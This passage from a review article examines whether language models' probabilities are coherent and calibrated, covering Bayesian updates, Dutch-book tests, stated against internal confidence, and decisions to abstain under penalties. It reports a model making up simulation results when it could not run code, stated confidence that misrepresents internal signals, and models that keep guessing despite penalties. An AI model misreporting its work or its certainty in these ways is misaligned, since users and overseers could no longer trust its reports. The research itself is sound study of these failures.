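| Family and size (billions of parameters) | Coefficient | Gradient of observed against expected updates | Updates in the right direction |
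|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia, 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3, 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3, 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |

Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size. It also rose with scores on all six ability benchmarks, and the relationship was statistically significant for four of them. The evidence on training data is weaker. In the Pythia models, whose developers published copies from different stages of training, the coefficient tended to rise with more training, but the trend was not statistically significant.

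### What the correlation hides

The correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates. If every observed update were half as large as Bayes' theorem requires, the correlation would still be 1. The gradient, which does measure size, should be 1 but is below 0.5 for every model in the table. With a gradient of 0.48, the agent with the barometer would raise the probability from 0.30 to only 0.45, instead of 0.63.

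Imran and colleagues don't know why all the models under-update, but they found lower gradients for evidence that the model considered less probable. Noise may partly explain the low gradients. The likelihood of a long phrase is a product of many token probabilities, and much of it depends on wording that has little to do with the author. This adds random error to the expected updates, which are on the horizontal axis, and error there flattens a fitted line. The models may therefore under-update less than the gradients indicate.

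The main result also depended on the choice of measure. In an earlier version, Imran and colleagues used the average squared difference between expected and observed updates, and concluded that larger models were less coherent. They later rejected this measure because a model that gave every token the same probability would get a perfect score.

Both results can be true. Suppose that for three pieces of evidence a small model's expected updates are −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and its observed updates are 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Both of its nonzero updates go in the wrong direction, yet its mean squared error is only 0.06. A large model with expected updates of −4, 0 and 4 and observed updates of −2, 0 and 2 gets the directions right, but its error is 2.67. The large model therefore does better on correlation but worse on error. Imran and colleagues suspect that a similar effect explains why Fluri and colleagues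 found so little improvement on Bayes' rule between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Neither measure shows what the token probabilities are about. People who name a favourite author before describing their taste may describe it differently from people who describe their taste first. A perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce that difference. Its three ratios would then violate Bayes' theorem even though its predictions were coherent, because the ratios concern different texts. The coefficient is therefore better evidence about trends between models than about how far any one model is from coherence.

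### The martingale property

Bayes' theorem also requires an agent's present credence to equal the credence it expects to have after seeing the evidence. This is called the martingale property. An agent that expects to be more confident of rain tomorrow should therefore already be more confident today. In the barometer example, the barometer will fall with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The agent's credence in rain will become 0.63 if it falls and 0.10 if it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.30, which is the agent's present credence.

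Researchers can test this property without supplying any evidence, by having a model answer one question many times with its earlier answers in view. Its own answers give it no new information, so its probabilities should not change on average. Suppose a model's first answer is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After answering A, it gives A a probability of 0.7 for the next answer, and after answering B, it gives A 0.45. The average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60, so the property holds. If the probability of A stayed at 0.6 after an answer of B, the average would be 0.66. The model would then drift towards A without new evidence, and an observer could predict the drift.

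In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran tests of this kind on artificial data such as sequences of zeros and ones. The property held over short sequences, but the predictions drifted over longer ones.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions, where they could read the probability of every possible answer directly. For example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to write a list of 100 answers to a single question. The probabilities, averaged over many such lists, drifted for about the first five answers and then settled, the reverse of the earlier pattern. They suggest that a few answers are enough to give the model a summary of its own uncertainty, which then steadies its predictions. They acknowledge that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it.

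They propose two remedies. The first is to ask the question in the ordinary way several times, in independent sessions, and put these "seed answers" at the start of the list. The second is to fine-tune the model with a penalty on the difference between its predictions for early and later answers, using the later ones as the target. Both reduced the drift, and they worked best together. For Llama, the effects on accuracy and on the expected calibration error (ECE) were as follows:

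| Procedure | Accuracy on TinyMMLU, ARC and CommonsenseQA | ECE on the same three tests |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 61.2%, 80.5%, 78.0% | 0.25, 0.13, 0.11 |
| List of answers | 46.0%, 62.6%, 50.0% | 0.18, 0.16, 0.13 |
| List with five seed answers | 61.2%, 80.7%, 78.0% | 0.13, 0.13, 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned model with five seed answers | 62.2%, 80.5%, 77.0% | 0.16, 0.08, 0.07 |

Kim and colleagues interpret the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which it cannot express immediately. This is hard to accept because, without seed answers, these probabilities gave the right answer on only half of the CommonsenseQA questions (second row), while the ordinary answer was right on 78%. Seed answers restore the accuracy, but they are ordinary answers, so the model may be copying their frequencies. The effect on calibration is also uneven. Seed answers alone halved the ECE on one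 test and nearly doubled it on another, although the fine-tuned model had a lower ECE than the ordinary answer on all three tests.

A model can satisfy the martingale property without updating sensibly. If it picks A with probability 0.6 and then repeats its first pick forever, its average probability for A is 0.6 at every step, so it passes the test even though it treats its own random choice as conclusive proof. A model can also fail the test for reasons other than incoherent beliefs. The instructions told the models to draw each answer independently of the previous ones, so the early drift may partly reflect difficulty in following an unusual instruction.

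In tests with actual evidence, models err in more than one direction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models overreacted to new data when they searched for good experimental conditions. Overreaction violates the martingale property, because a credence that overshoots tends to fall back later, which makes its next move predictable. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly updated as they should on flips of a biased coin, and that their errors came mainly from inaccurate priors. Language models therefore do not all under-update as the base models did.

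### Three Dutch books

Before comparing models' updates with exact solutions, Filbry and colleagues checked whether the models' answers formed a probability distribution at all. They wrote ten sets of forecasting questions for each of three tests. These are examples of failures by Gemini 2.5 Pro when it answered in separate sessions:

| Test | First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
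| Same event reworded | Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures before 2027? | 10% |
| A set and its subset | Will Nvidia's share price close below $150 on any day in 2026? | 80% | Will it close below $140? | 90% |
| An event and its complement | Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will China not do so? | 88% |

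A close below $140 is also a close below $150, so a bettor could buy the $150 ticket for 0.80, sell the $140 ticket for 0.90, and keep at least 0.10.

The high violation rates in separate sessions are partly due to strict scoring, because even the smallest difference between single answers drawn at a temperature of 0.7 counted as a failure. Each subset test used six thresholds, which form 15 pairs, and one reversed pair was enough to fail the test. One rewording also changed the meaning of a question about whether courts would "block" restrictions on postal voting by replacing "block" with "strike down", although a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

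When the models answered the related questions in a single conversation, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B failed one of the 30 sets. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a reasoning mode, also improved but remained less coherent. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation that connects separate conversations. They therefore put the prior, the evidence and the request for a posterior in the same conversation for the update experiments.

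### Updates with a known answer

The first of their two tasks is Twenty Questions, played with 40 animals. The model estimated how well each animal fitted all the answers so far. The researchers compared these estimates with those obtained by combining the model's own probabilities for the individual answers, so the test measures only whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other. The second task uses worlds of invented proteins. The prompt gives every prior and likelihood, so the correct posterior is known. There were five such worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments.

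Five open models were tested without reasoning: Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.6. In both tasks, their probabilities soon departed from those Bayes' theorem gives. The models also chose each next question or experiment, and they ended up giving the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an agent that followed Bayes' theorem throughout did.

A smaller example with four equally likely proteins illustrates the typical mistake. One measurement was 29 times as likely for the first protein as for the second, and practically ruled out the other two. The odds of the first protein against the second should have become 29 to 1, a probability of 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave the first protein a probability of 0.643, or odds of 1.8 to 1. It gave the highest probability to the right protein and ruled out the right two, but its log-odds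 between the remaining two moved only about a sixth as far as they should have. With reasoning, it gave 0.967.

Reasoning also helped in Twenty Questions, where Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Reasoning was not enough for a harder version of the protein task, in which no simple formula gives the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified simulation as the right method, but it had no way to run one and made up the results. In one case it gave a protein a probability of 0.847 when the correct figure was 0.261. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation and got 0.266.

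These results show that current models can carry out Bayesian inference when the numbers are available. The reasoning texts contain the formula, the likelihoods and the arithmetic. The results show less about how a model weighs a rumour or a vague news report, for which it has to supply the likelihoods itself. Potash's items had the same divide between stated numbers and vague language.

### When a Bayesian update is the worse one

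If a model supplies the likelihoods, following Bayes' theorem may not be desirable. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, tested several ways of having a model incorporate evidence. According to Filbry and colleagues, the method is to fix four hypotheses, ask the model for its priors and likelihoods, and multiply them to get the posterior the model ought to have. The next step is to measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that posterior and the one the model actually gives. Chen and colleagues call the deviation from a Bayesian update the information processing gap.

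Some of the procedures produced nearly Bayesian updates. Others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb and, surprisingly, these often did better on the task itself. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities are inaccurate, so applying Bayes' theorem to them exactly leads to bad answers.

Suppose, for example, that a model assigns a falling barometer a likelihood ratio of 16 when the true ratio is 4. From a prior of 0.3, Bayes' theorem would then require a probability of 0.87. If the model moves only half as far on the log-odds scale, it multiplies its odds by 4 instead of 16 and arrives at 0.63, which is correct because the two errors cancel. Training this model to update as Bayes' theorem requires would make its forecasts worse unless its likelihoods improved as well.

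### More Bayesian on average, still incoherent in detail

Imran and colleagues found that larger models are more Bayesian, while Filbry and colleagues found violations in most of their tests across sessions. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the data that show improvement with size also show frequent violations. Even the best coefficient, 0.74, leaves about 45% of the variation in the model's updates unexplained, and that model changed its probabilities in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

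Counts of violations can also stay high while models improve, because a sum of 1.01 for an event and its complement counts as a violation just as a sum of 1.23 does. Averages can hide errors, because errors in different directions can cancel. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models, one of them GPT-4o, gave nearly optimal posteriors in a problem about doctors and nurses, but their answers shifted substantially with the order in which the researchers asked for the estimates. Nothing in Bayes' theorem makes the answers depend on the order of the questions.

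The trend with size also comes from base models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, none of which reasoned before answering, so we can only guess whether it holds for today's frontier systems. In newer models, switching on reasoning or providing a programming tool turned poor updates into nearly exact ones without any change in size.

### Beliefs that new information contradicts

An agent can't use Bayes' theorem to revise a belief it is certain of, because a credence of 1 corresponds to infinite odds, which no finite amount of contrary evidence can reduce. Philosophers and computer scientists use another theory for this case, called AGM after its founders Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. It deals with statements an agent simply accepts or rejects, and requires the agent to accept the new information, remain consistent and give up no more than necessary. Someone who believes a parcel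 came by train and then learns that it came by lorry instead should drop the first belief, but has no reason to change their mind about who sent it.

*AGM-Bench* tested seven models on 2,400 artificial scenarios of this kind. All of them usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions. But they gave up beliefs that the new information did not affect, and over a series of revisions they kept information that had been withdrawn. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster over several. Gemma's consistency over ten questions in the animal game may not extend to cases where information is withdrawn, because each answer in that game only added to the earlier ones.

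## Calibrated confidence that is still incoherent

Bayes' theorem and the probability axioms constrain how a model's probabilities fit together, while calibration measures how well those probabilities match the facts. Researchers can measure calibration only on questions with known answers, but they have studied it for longer than coherence, and the early results were encouraging.

### From token probabilities to stated confidence

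In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and recorded the token probability of each option's letter. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size in almost all cases. But when "none of the above" replaced the last option, accuracy and calibration both got worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

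The models then wrote their own answers and judged whether these were true. Without examples in the prompt, the probability they assigned to "True" was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Examples improved the calibration, and models judged an answer better when they saw several of their own answers to the same question.

In a third experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would be right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, so if 20 were right, the target was 2/3. The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other tasks they were often too low, but they still tended to be higher when the model was right. The AUROC was 0.86 for trivia, 0.93 for arithmetic and 0.61 for completing passages of text.

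Chat models get further training, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer. This training tends to make token probabilities too extreme. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) attributes this to the training objective. Suppose A is the right answer to 70% of the questions that look alike to a model. A model trained by imitation does best by giving A a probability of 0.7, but a model rewarded for each right answer does best by always answering A. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of their RLHF models. With two options, this temperature lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86.

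In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked chat models to state their confidence instead. They could not see most commercial models' token probabilities, so they estimated them from the share of ten samples that gave the same answer. The table shows GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on general trivia, science questions and questions that invite common misconceptions.

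| Source of GPT-4's confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated probability, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated probabilities, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Verbal confidence was better calibrated, and asking for four guesses with a probability for each often cut calibration error by half or more. The advantage was less consistent for Llama 2, and Claude 1 did worse on science questions when it gave a single guess.

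Later studies disagree about the best way to measure a model's confidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that confidence expressed in words worked better than both stated numbers and token probabilities. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models on multiple-choice questions and found that token probabilities were better calibrated than verbal confidence, which also varied more across languages. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, with the worst failures where accuracy was low and the token probabilities were spread out. Tian and colleagues' result therefore applies to certain chat models from 2023, not to language models in general.

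### A calibrated forecaster that contradicts itself

Even perfect calibration would not make a model coherent. Suppose it rains on half of all days and a model always gives rain a probability of 0.5. In separate sessions, the model gives "rain or snow" a probability of 0.9 on half the days and 0.3 on the rest. These 100 invented days fit its answers:

| | First 50 days | Other 50 days |
|---|---|---|
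| Stated probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stated probability of rain or snow | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Days with rain | 38 | 12 |
| Days with rain or snow | 45 | 15 |

Both sets of answers are calibrated. It rains on 50 of the 100 days, and rain or snow falls on 90% of the days in the first group and 30% in the second. Yet on each day in the second group, the model rates "rain" as more likely than "rain or snow", although every rainy day counts as a day with rain or snow. A bettor could buy the "rain or snow" ticket for 0.30, sell the "rain" ticket for 0.50 and keep at least 0.20, which is an arbitrage profit of 0.1 per unit staked. The contradiction appears only on individual days, because the average answers, 0.5 and 0.6, are coherent, as Kato's theorem requires.

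The incoherence also shows that the model leaves information unused when it answers the first question, since it can evidently tell the two kinds of day apart when it answers the second. If it gave rain a probability of 0.76 on the first 50 days and 0.24 on the others, its answers would be coherent as well as calibrated, and its Brier score for rain would fall from 0.25 to 0.18.

The example also shows that calibration depends on the choice of questions. The constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated over all 100 days but off by 26 percentage points in each half. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes this argument using the questions a model gets wrong. That subset is unfair because even an ideal forecaster looks overconfident if we count only its misses. Subsets by topic or difficulty, which the paper also mentions, are better examples.

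### Three axes of confidence

Matta and colleagues presented a benchmark called CoherenceBench at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It scores confidence on three axes:

- **Structural coherence:** the probabilities of competing answers sum to 1, the confidence in a two-step question equals the product of the confidences in its steps, and a question is never rated likelier to be answered correctly than an easier one it logically includes.
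- **Faithfulness:** confidence stays the same when the question or the answer is reworded.
- **Usefulness:** confidence is calibrated and is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Their main experiments used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, which answered each question 16 times. They measured its confidence by the probability it stated, by the token probability of "True", and by the share of the 16 answers that agreed. Their calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap, so it weights large gaps more heavily than the ECE does.

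| Measure | Stated probability | Agreement among 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum over competing answers from 1 | 5.06 | 0 by construction |
| Average error in the product rule | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Easier question gets lower confidence | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| Average difference between rewordings | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Calibration error | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.83 |

Stated confidence seems more coherent in the three rows below the first only because most of the stated numbers were close to 1. If a model is certain of both steps and of the whole, the product rule holds automatically, since 1 × 1 = 1. The incoherence is visible in the first row, where a distance of 5.06 means that the competing answers to a question had a total probability of about 6, as if the model had given six incompatible answers and called each one almost certain.

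The 31% figure comes from two-step questions. For example, answering "In which country was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?" requires identifying Jørn Utzon and knowing that he was born in Denmark. The easier question includes his name. If 14 of 16 answers to the full question are "Denmark" but only 10 of 16 answers to the easier one are, confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.63 when it should stay the same or rise.

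This is weaker evidence of incoherent beliefs than it seems. The comparison treats the spread of a model's answers as its credence, which Matta and colleagues state is an assumption. They reply that even if the assumption is false, the numbers can't serve as coherent probabilities. Users therefore have good reason not to rely on the numbers, but the incoherence may come from the measurement rather than the model's beliefs.

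Chance also contributes. With 16 samples and a true share of 0.7, the standard error is 0.11, so two questions with equal true shares will often come out in the wrong order. Matta and colleagues tested for noise by comparing 4, 8 and 16 samples and found that inconsistency grew with more samples, but they tested reworded questions, not easier ones.

The rule about easier questions also holds strictly only if the easier version keeps every clue. A coherent agent that didn't know Jørn Utzon designed the Opera House could be 90% sure that the building's architect was born in Denmark, but only 60% sure where Utzon was born. In smaller tests on five other models, violation rates ranged from 14% to 40%, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points.

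### Better calibration, uneven effects on coherence

Matta and colleagues say that RLHF and step-by-step reasoning improve usefulness without restoring coherence, but their detailed results are more mixed. A version of Llama 3.1 70B with further RLHF had a lower calibration error (0.325 instead of 0.365), but its product-rule errors grew by 15%. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.591 to 0.498, no better than chance.

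Telling Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its product-rule error from 0.244 to 0.144, so reasoning repaired part of the structural incoherence. But the difference between rewordings barely changed, from 0.498 to 0.488. Both comparisons used older models and only 200 questions per task, so they don't show how much reasoning would help a current model.

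Developers can also train models directly to state better-calibrated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that rewarding only right answers does not penalise guessing and often makes calibration worse. A right answer earns the same reward whether the model states a confidence of 60% or 99%. The paper's method subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence from the reward, so the model earns the highest expected reward by stating its actual credence.

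The Brier score measures each answer separately. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou propose Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, which penalises a model when a bettor could make a Dutch book against its answers to related questions, for which they use four templates. In the rain and snow example, this penalty would apply on all of the second 50 days, whereas the Brier score for the rain forecasts doesn't depend on the other question.

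Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation produced more structurally coherent confidence than fine-tuning on the Brier score, both on the training distribution and outside it. The result outside the training distribution is more informative, because a method that trains for coherence should do well on tests of coherence. It doesn't show that the confidence was more accurate. Brier training would also lead to coherence if it succeeded completely, because the true probabilities given the same information are coherent. But each right or wrong answer is a noisy signal of the underlying probability, while the bettor's profit can be calculated exactly from the answers. Andrews and Sarkar see the same advantage in training against Dutch books.

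How far such training generalises may depend on how many statements the bets combine. Dragonevskiy predicts that a model trained against bets of limited complexity will become coherent on new examples of the same logical patterns, but not on more complex patterns. Such a model could learn to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 100%, yet still give three rival teams chances of winning the same competition that add up to 150%.

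### Confidence that follows consistency

Training can make a model's confidence match its accuracy without giving it a general ability to detect its mistakes. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten small open models to predict how likely they were to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The models made each prediction before answering, without written reasoning. The study measured a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option.

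The researchers compared the predictions with accuracy and with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours one option, whether right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy, the sum of −p log p over the options' probabilities. Equal probabilities give a consistency of 0, and certainty gives 1. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, for a consistency of 0.88. If the favoured option is right, the model's accuracy is 0.97, so consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy. If the favoured option is wrong, the model's accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is still 0.88.

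Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but a change in measurement may explain part of the increase. Yax and colleagues read the later predictions with a probe, a simple formula fitted to the network's internal activity.

What the trained predictions followed depended on the questions. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B:

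| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, on topics absent from training | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, similar to the training questions | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the model often predicted that it would answer correctly when it reliably chose the same wrong option. When models trained on arithmetic faced medical or general science questions, their predictions also matched how consistently they answered. Over 38,581 test questions, predictions matched accuracy less closely and consistency more closely as the questions became less like the training data.

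Yax and colleagues compare a model whose confidence tracks its accuracy to an outside observer who has seen how well the model does on a subject. That knowledge helps little on an unfamiliar subject. Consistency can be used as a signal on any question, because it depends only on the model's own tendency to favour an answer. But a model can favour a false answer as strongly as a true one, so errors it makes consistently may be impossible to detect from inside the model. In experiments on abstention, Kumaran and colleagues similarly found that internal activity just before the answer predicted both stated and token-based confidence fairly well, but separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.

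Inconsistency can also mislead, because a question may have several correct answers. A model asked to name a composite number below 100 could give a different number every time and always be right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compared questions with one, two, four and six valid answers. As the number of valid answers rose, the models became more accurate but less confident.

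These findings suggest one reason why calibration training may not remove incoherence. A model can answer one question consistently without answering a related one consistently, even if one question logically includes the other. However, Yax and colleagues' results come from small models that answered without reasoning. A model that reasons can check an answer by a second method, which might reveal some mistakes it would otherwise repeat.

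### A few round numbers

The tendency to use round numbers also makes stated confidence coarse. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3-32B classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It used only eight different confidence values across the whole dataset, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern.

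This matters when a user wants to accept only answers above a certain confidence. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, a user had to reject 39.7%, because the model's confidence values allowed no threshold in between.

Merdjanovska and colleagues obtained finer-grained confidence scores by averaging over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their token probabilities. If the first digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the second is 5 or 0 with equal probability, the confidence is 88 + 2.5 = 90.5%. This produced 630 distinct values on the film reviews, and a user now had to reject only 28.1% of the answers to reach 98% accuracy. Calibration barely changed, with the ECE across four datasets going from 0.235 to 0.234.

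*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found the same pattern in six models, each of which used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% confidence on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95% most often, and 85% of those answers were right. Confidence was slightly more informative on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual scale from 0 to 100.

Rounding explains some incoherence but not all of it. Credences of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34 in three competing answers would each become 0.35 when rounded to the nearest 0.05, for a total of 1.05. But rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so it can't give rain a higher probability than "rain or snow", and it can't turn a total of 1 into a total of 6.

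### Stated certainty and internal signals

A model's internal activity can contain more information than the confidence it states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced how models produce stated confidence by altering their internal activity at different positions in the text and blocking information flow between those positions. The models gathered the relevant signal while producing the answer, stored it at the first position after the answer and retrieved it when they had to state a number. This stored signal predicted stated confidence better than token probabilities alone.

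*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) measured this loss in a small forecasting model. When the model stated a probability of 0.93, its forecasts came true 70% of the time, and when it stated 0.75, they came true 44% of the time. A probe of its internal activity had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a sharper contrast: probes had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on items where stated confidence performed close to chance.

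A probe of this kind learns from answers that researchers have marked as right or wrong, so some of its calibration comes from those marks. Its calibration is therefore not enough to show that the model has a better probability than the one it states. The results of Yax and colleagues also give reason to doubt that the probe would work as well on unfamiliar questions. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and steers its stated confidence towards that estimate.

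Models more often express certainty through wording than through numbers. Researchers call the match between wording and internal confidence faithful calibration, and score each sentence by

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Decisiveness is how certain the sentence sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. If "It is almost certainly Denmark" has a decisiveness of 0.9 and the model's internal confidence is 0.6, the score is 0.7. Unlike ordinary calibration, the score doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

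A simple average can overstate how well a model's wording matches its internal confidence. A model that always sounds completely certain scores 0.95 on claims with an internal confidence of 0.95, even though its wording never varies. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) therefore uses a measure that takes the level of internal confidence into account. If those levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the model that always sounds certain scores only 0.5.

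*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied the score to each step of a model's written reasoning. Reasoning did not automatically make the wording more faithful, and prompts that helped ordinary chat models did not help reasoning models. The paper estimated internal confidence from token probabilities, hidden activity and agreement between repeated samples. These estimates often disagreed, so the same sentence could be overconfident by one estimate and faithful by another.

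## Answering or abstaining when errors are penalised

A model that states 60% confidence may still act as if it were certain. Experimenters can test whether stated confidence affects behaviour by penalising wrong answers, letting the model abstain, and observing when it does. Two teams published such tests in January and March 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models keep answering regardless of the penalty or their stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that a model's confidence causes it to answer or abstain.

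### The threshold for a given penalty

In RiskEval, a test by Wang and colleagues, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstention earns 0. With C = λ and B = 1, the decision threshold C/(C + B) is λ/(1 + λ). Suppose a model is 60% confident and the penalty is 10. Answering has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so the model should abstain. It should answer only if its confidence is above 10/11, or about 91%. The penalties ranged from 0.1, where the threshold is 9%, to 100, where it is 99%.

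Ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The prompt gave the points for each result but not the threshold, and asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence.

The models abstained about as often when the penalty for a wrong answer rose a thousandfold. Their stated confidence also changed little, which is reasonable, because the size of the penalty is not evidence about whether an answer is right.

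To compare scores across penalties, Wang and colleagues divided the average score by 1 + λ. A model that answers everything then scores its accuracy minus the threshold. At a penalty of 10, such a model scores 0.20 − 0.91 = −0.71 if it is right 20% of the time, while a model that always abstains scores 0. They also calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. The table gives averages for Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more.

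| Model | Average stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Score, model decides | Score, threshold imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | 0.47 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

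### How much the ignored confidence was worth

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have good estimates of their own uncertainty but fail to act on them. The results on Humanity's Last Exam support only the claim that models fail to act on their estimates. The expected calibration error was between 0.47 and 0.85 for the ten models, so the estimates themselves were badly wrong. Even when a program made the models abstain whenever their confidence was below 91%, all ten scored below 0, and a user would have done better to reject every answer. GPT-5-nano came close to 0 because its confidence was so low that the program made it abstain almost every time.

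Overconfidence can make a model look consistent. At these penalties, Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions matched its stated confidence in 62% of cases, the highest rate of any model, compared with 19% for GPT-5-nano. Gemini's rate was high because its stated confidence was so often near-certain that answering was consistent with it, but it lost more points than GPT-5-nano.

GPQA Diamond is a fairer test because some of the models were reasonably well calibrated on it. GPT-5-nano had a calibration error of 0.09 and an average confidence of 0.68. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions matched that confidence in only 0.5% of cases. It scored −0.274, whereas applying the threshold would have given it 0. This is a clear failure of action consistency that poor calibration can't explain.

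On the school mathematics problems, the same model was instead underconfident. It stated an average confidence of 81% but was right about 97% of the time. Making it abstain whenever its stated confidence fell below the threshold slightly lowered its score over all penalties, from 0.434 to 0.425.

In case the models had overlooked the option to abstain, Wang and colleagues added an instruction to use the stated confidence to decide whether to answer, and to write "ABSTAIN" if it was too low. This changed almost nothing. But the prompt still asked for the best answer before the confidence, so a model that followed that order had already answered by the time it stated the confidence it was supposed to use.

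### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models should be expected to answer habitually, given how developers grade them. They compare models to students taking an exam where a wrong answer scores zero, the same as "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

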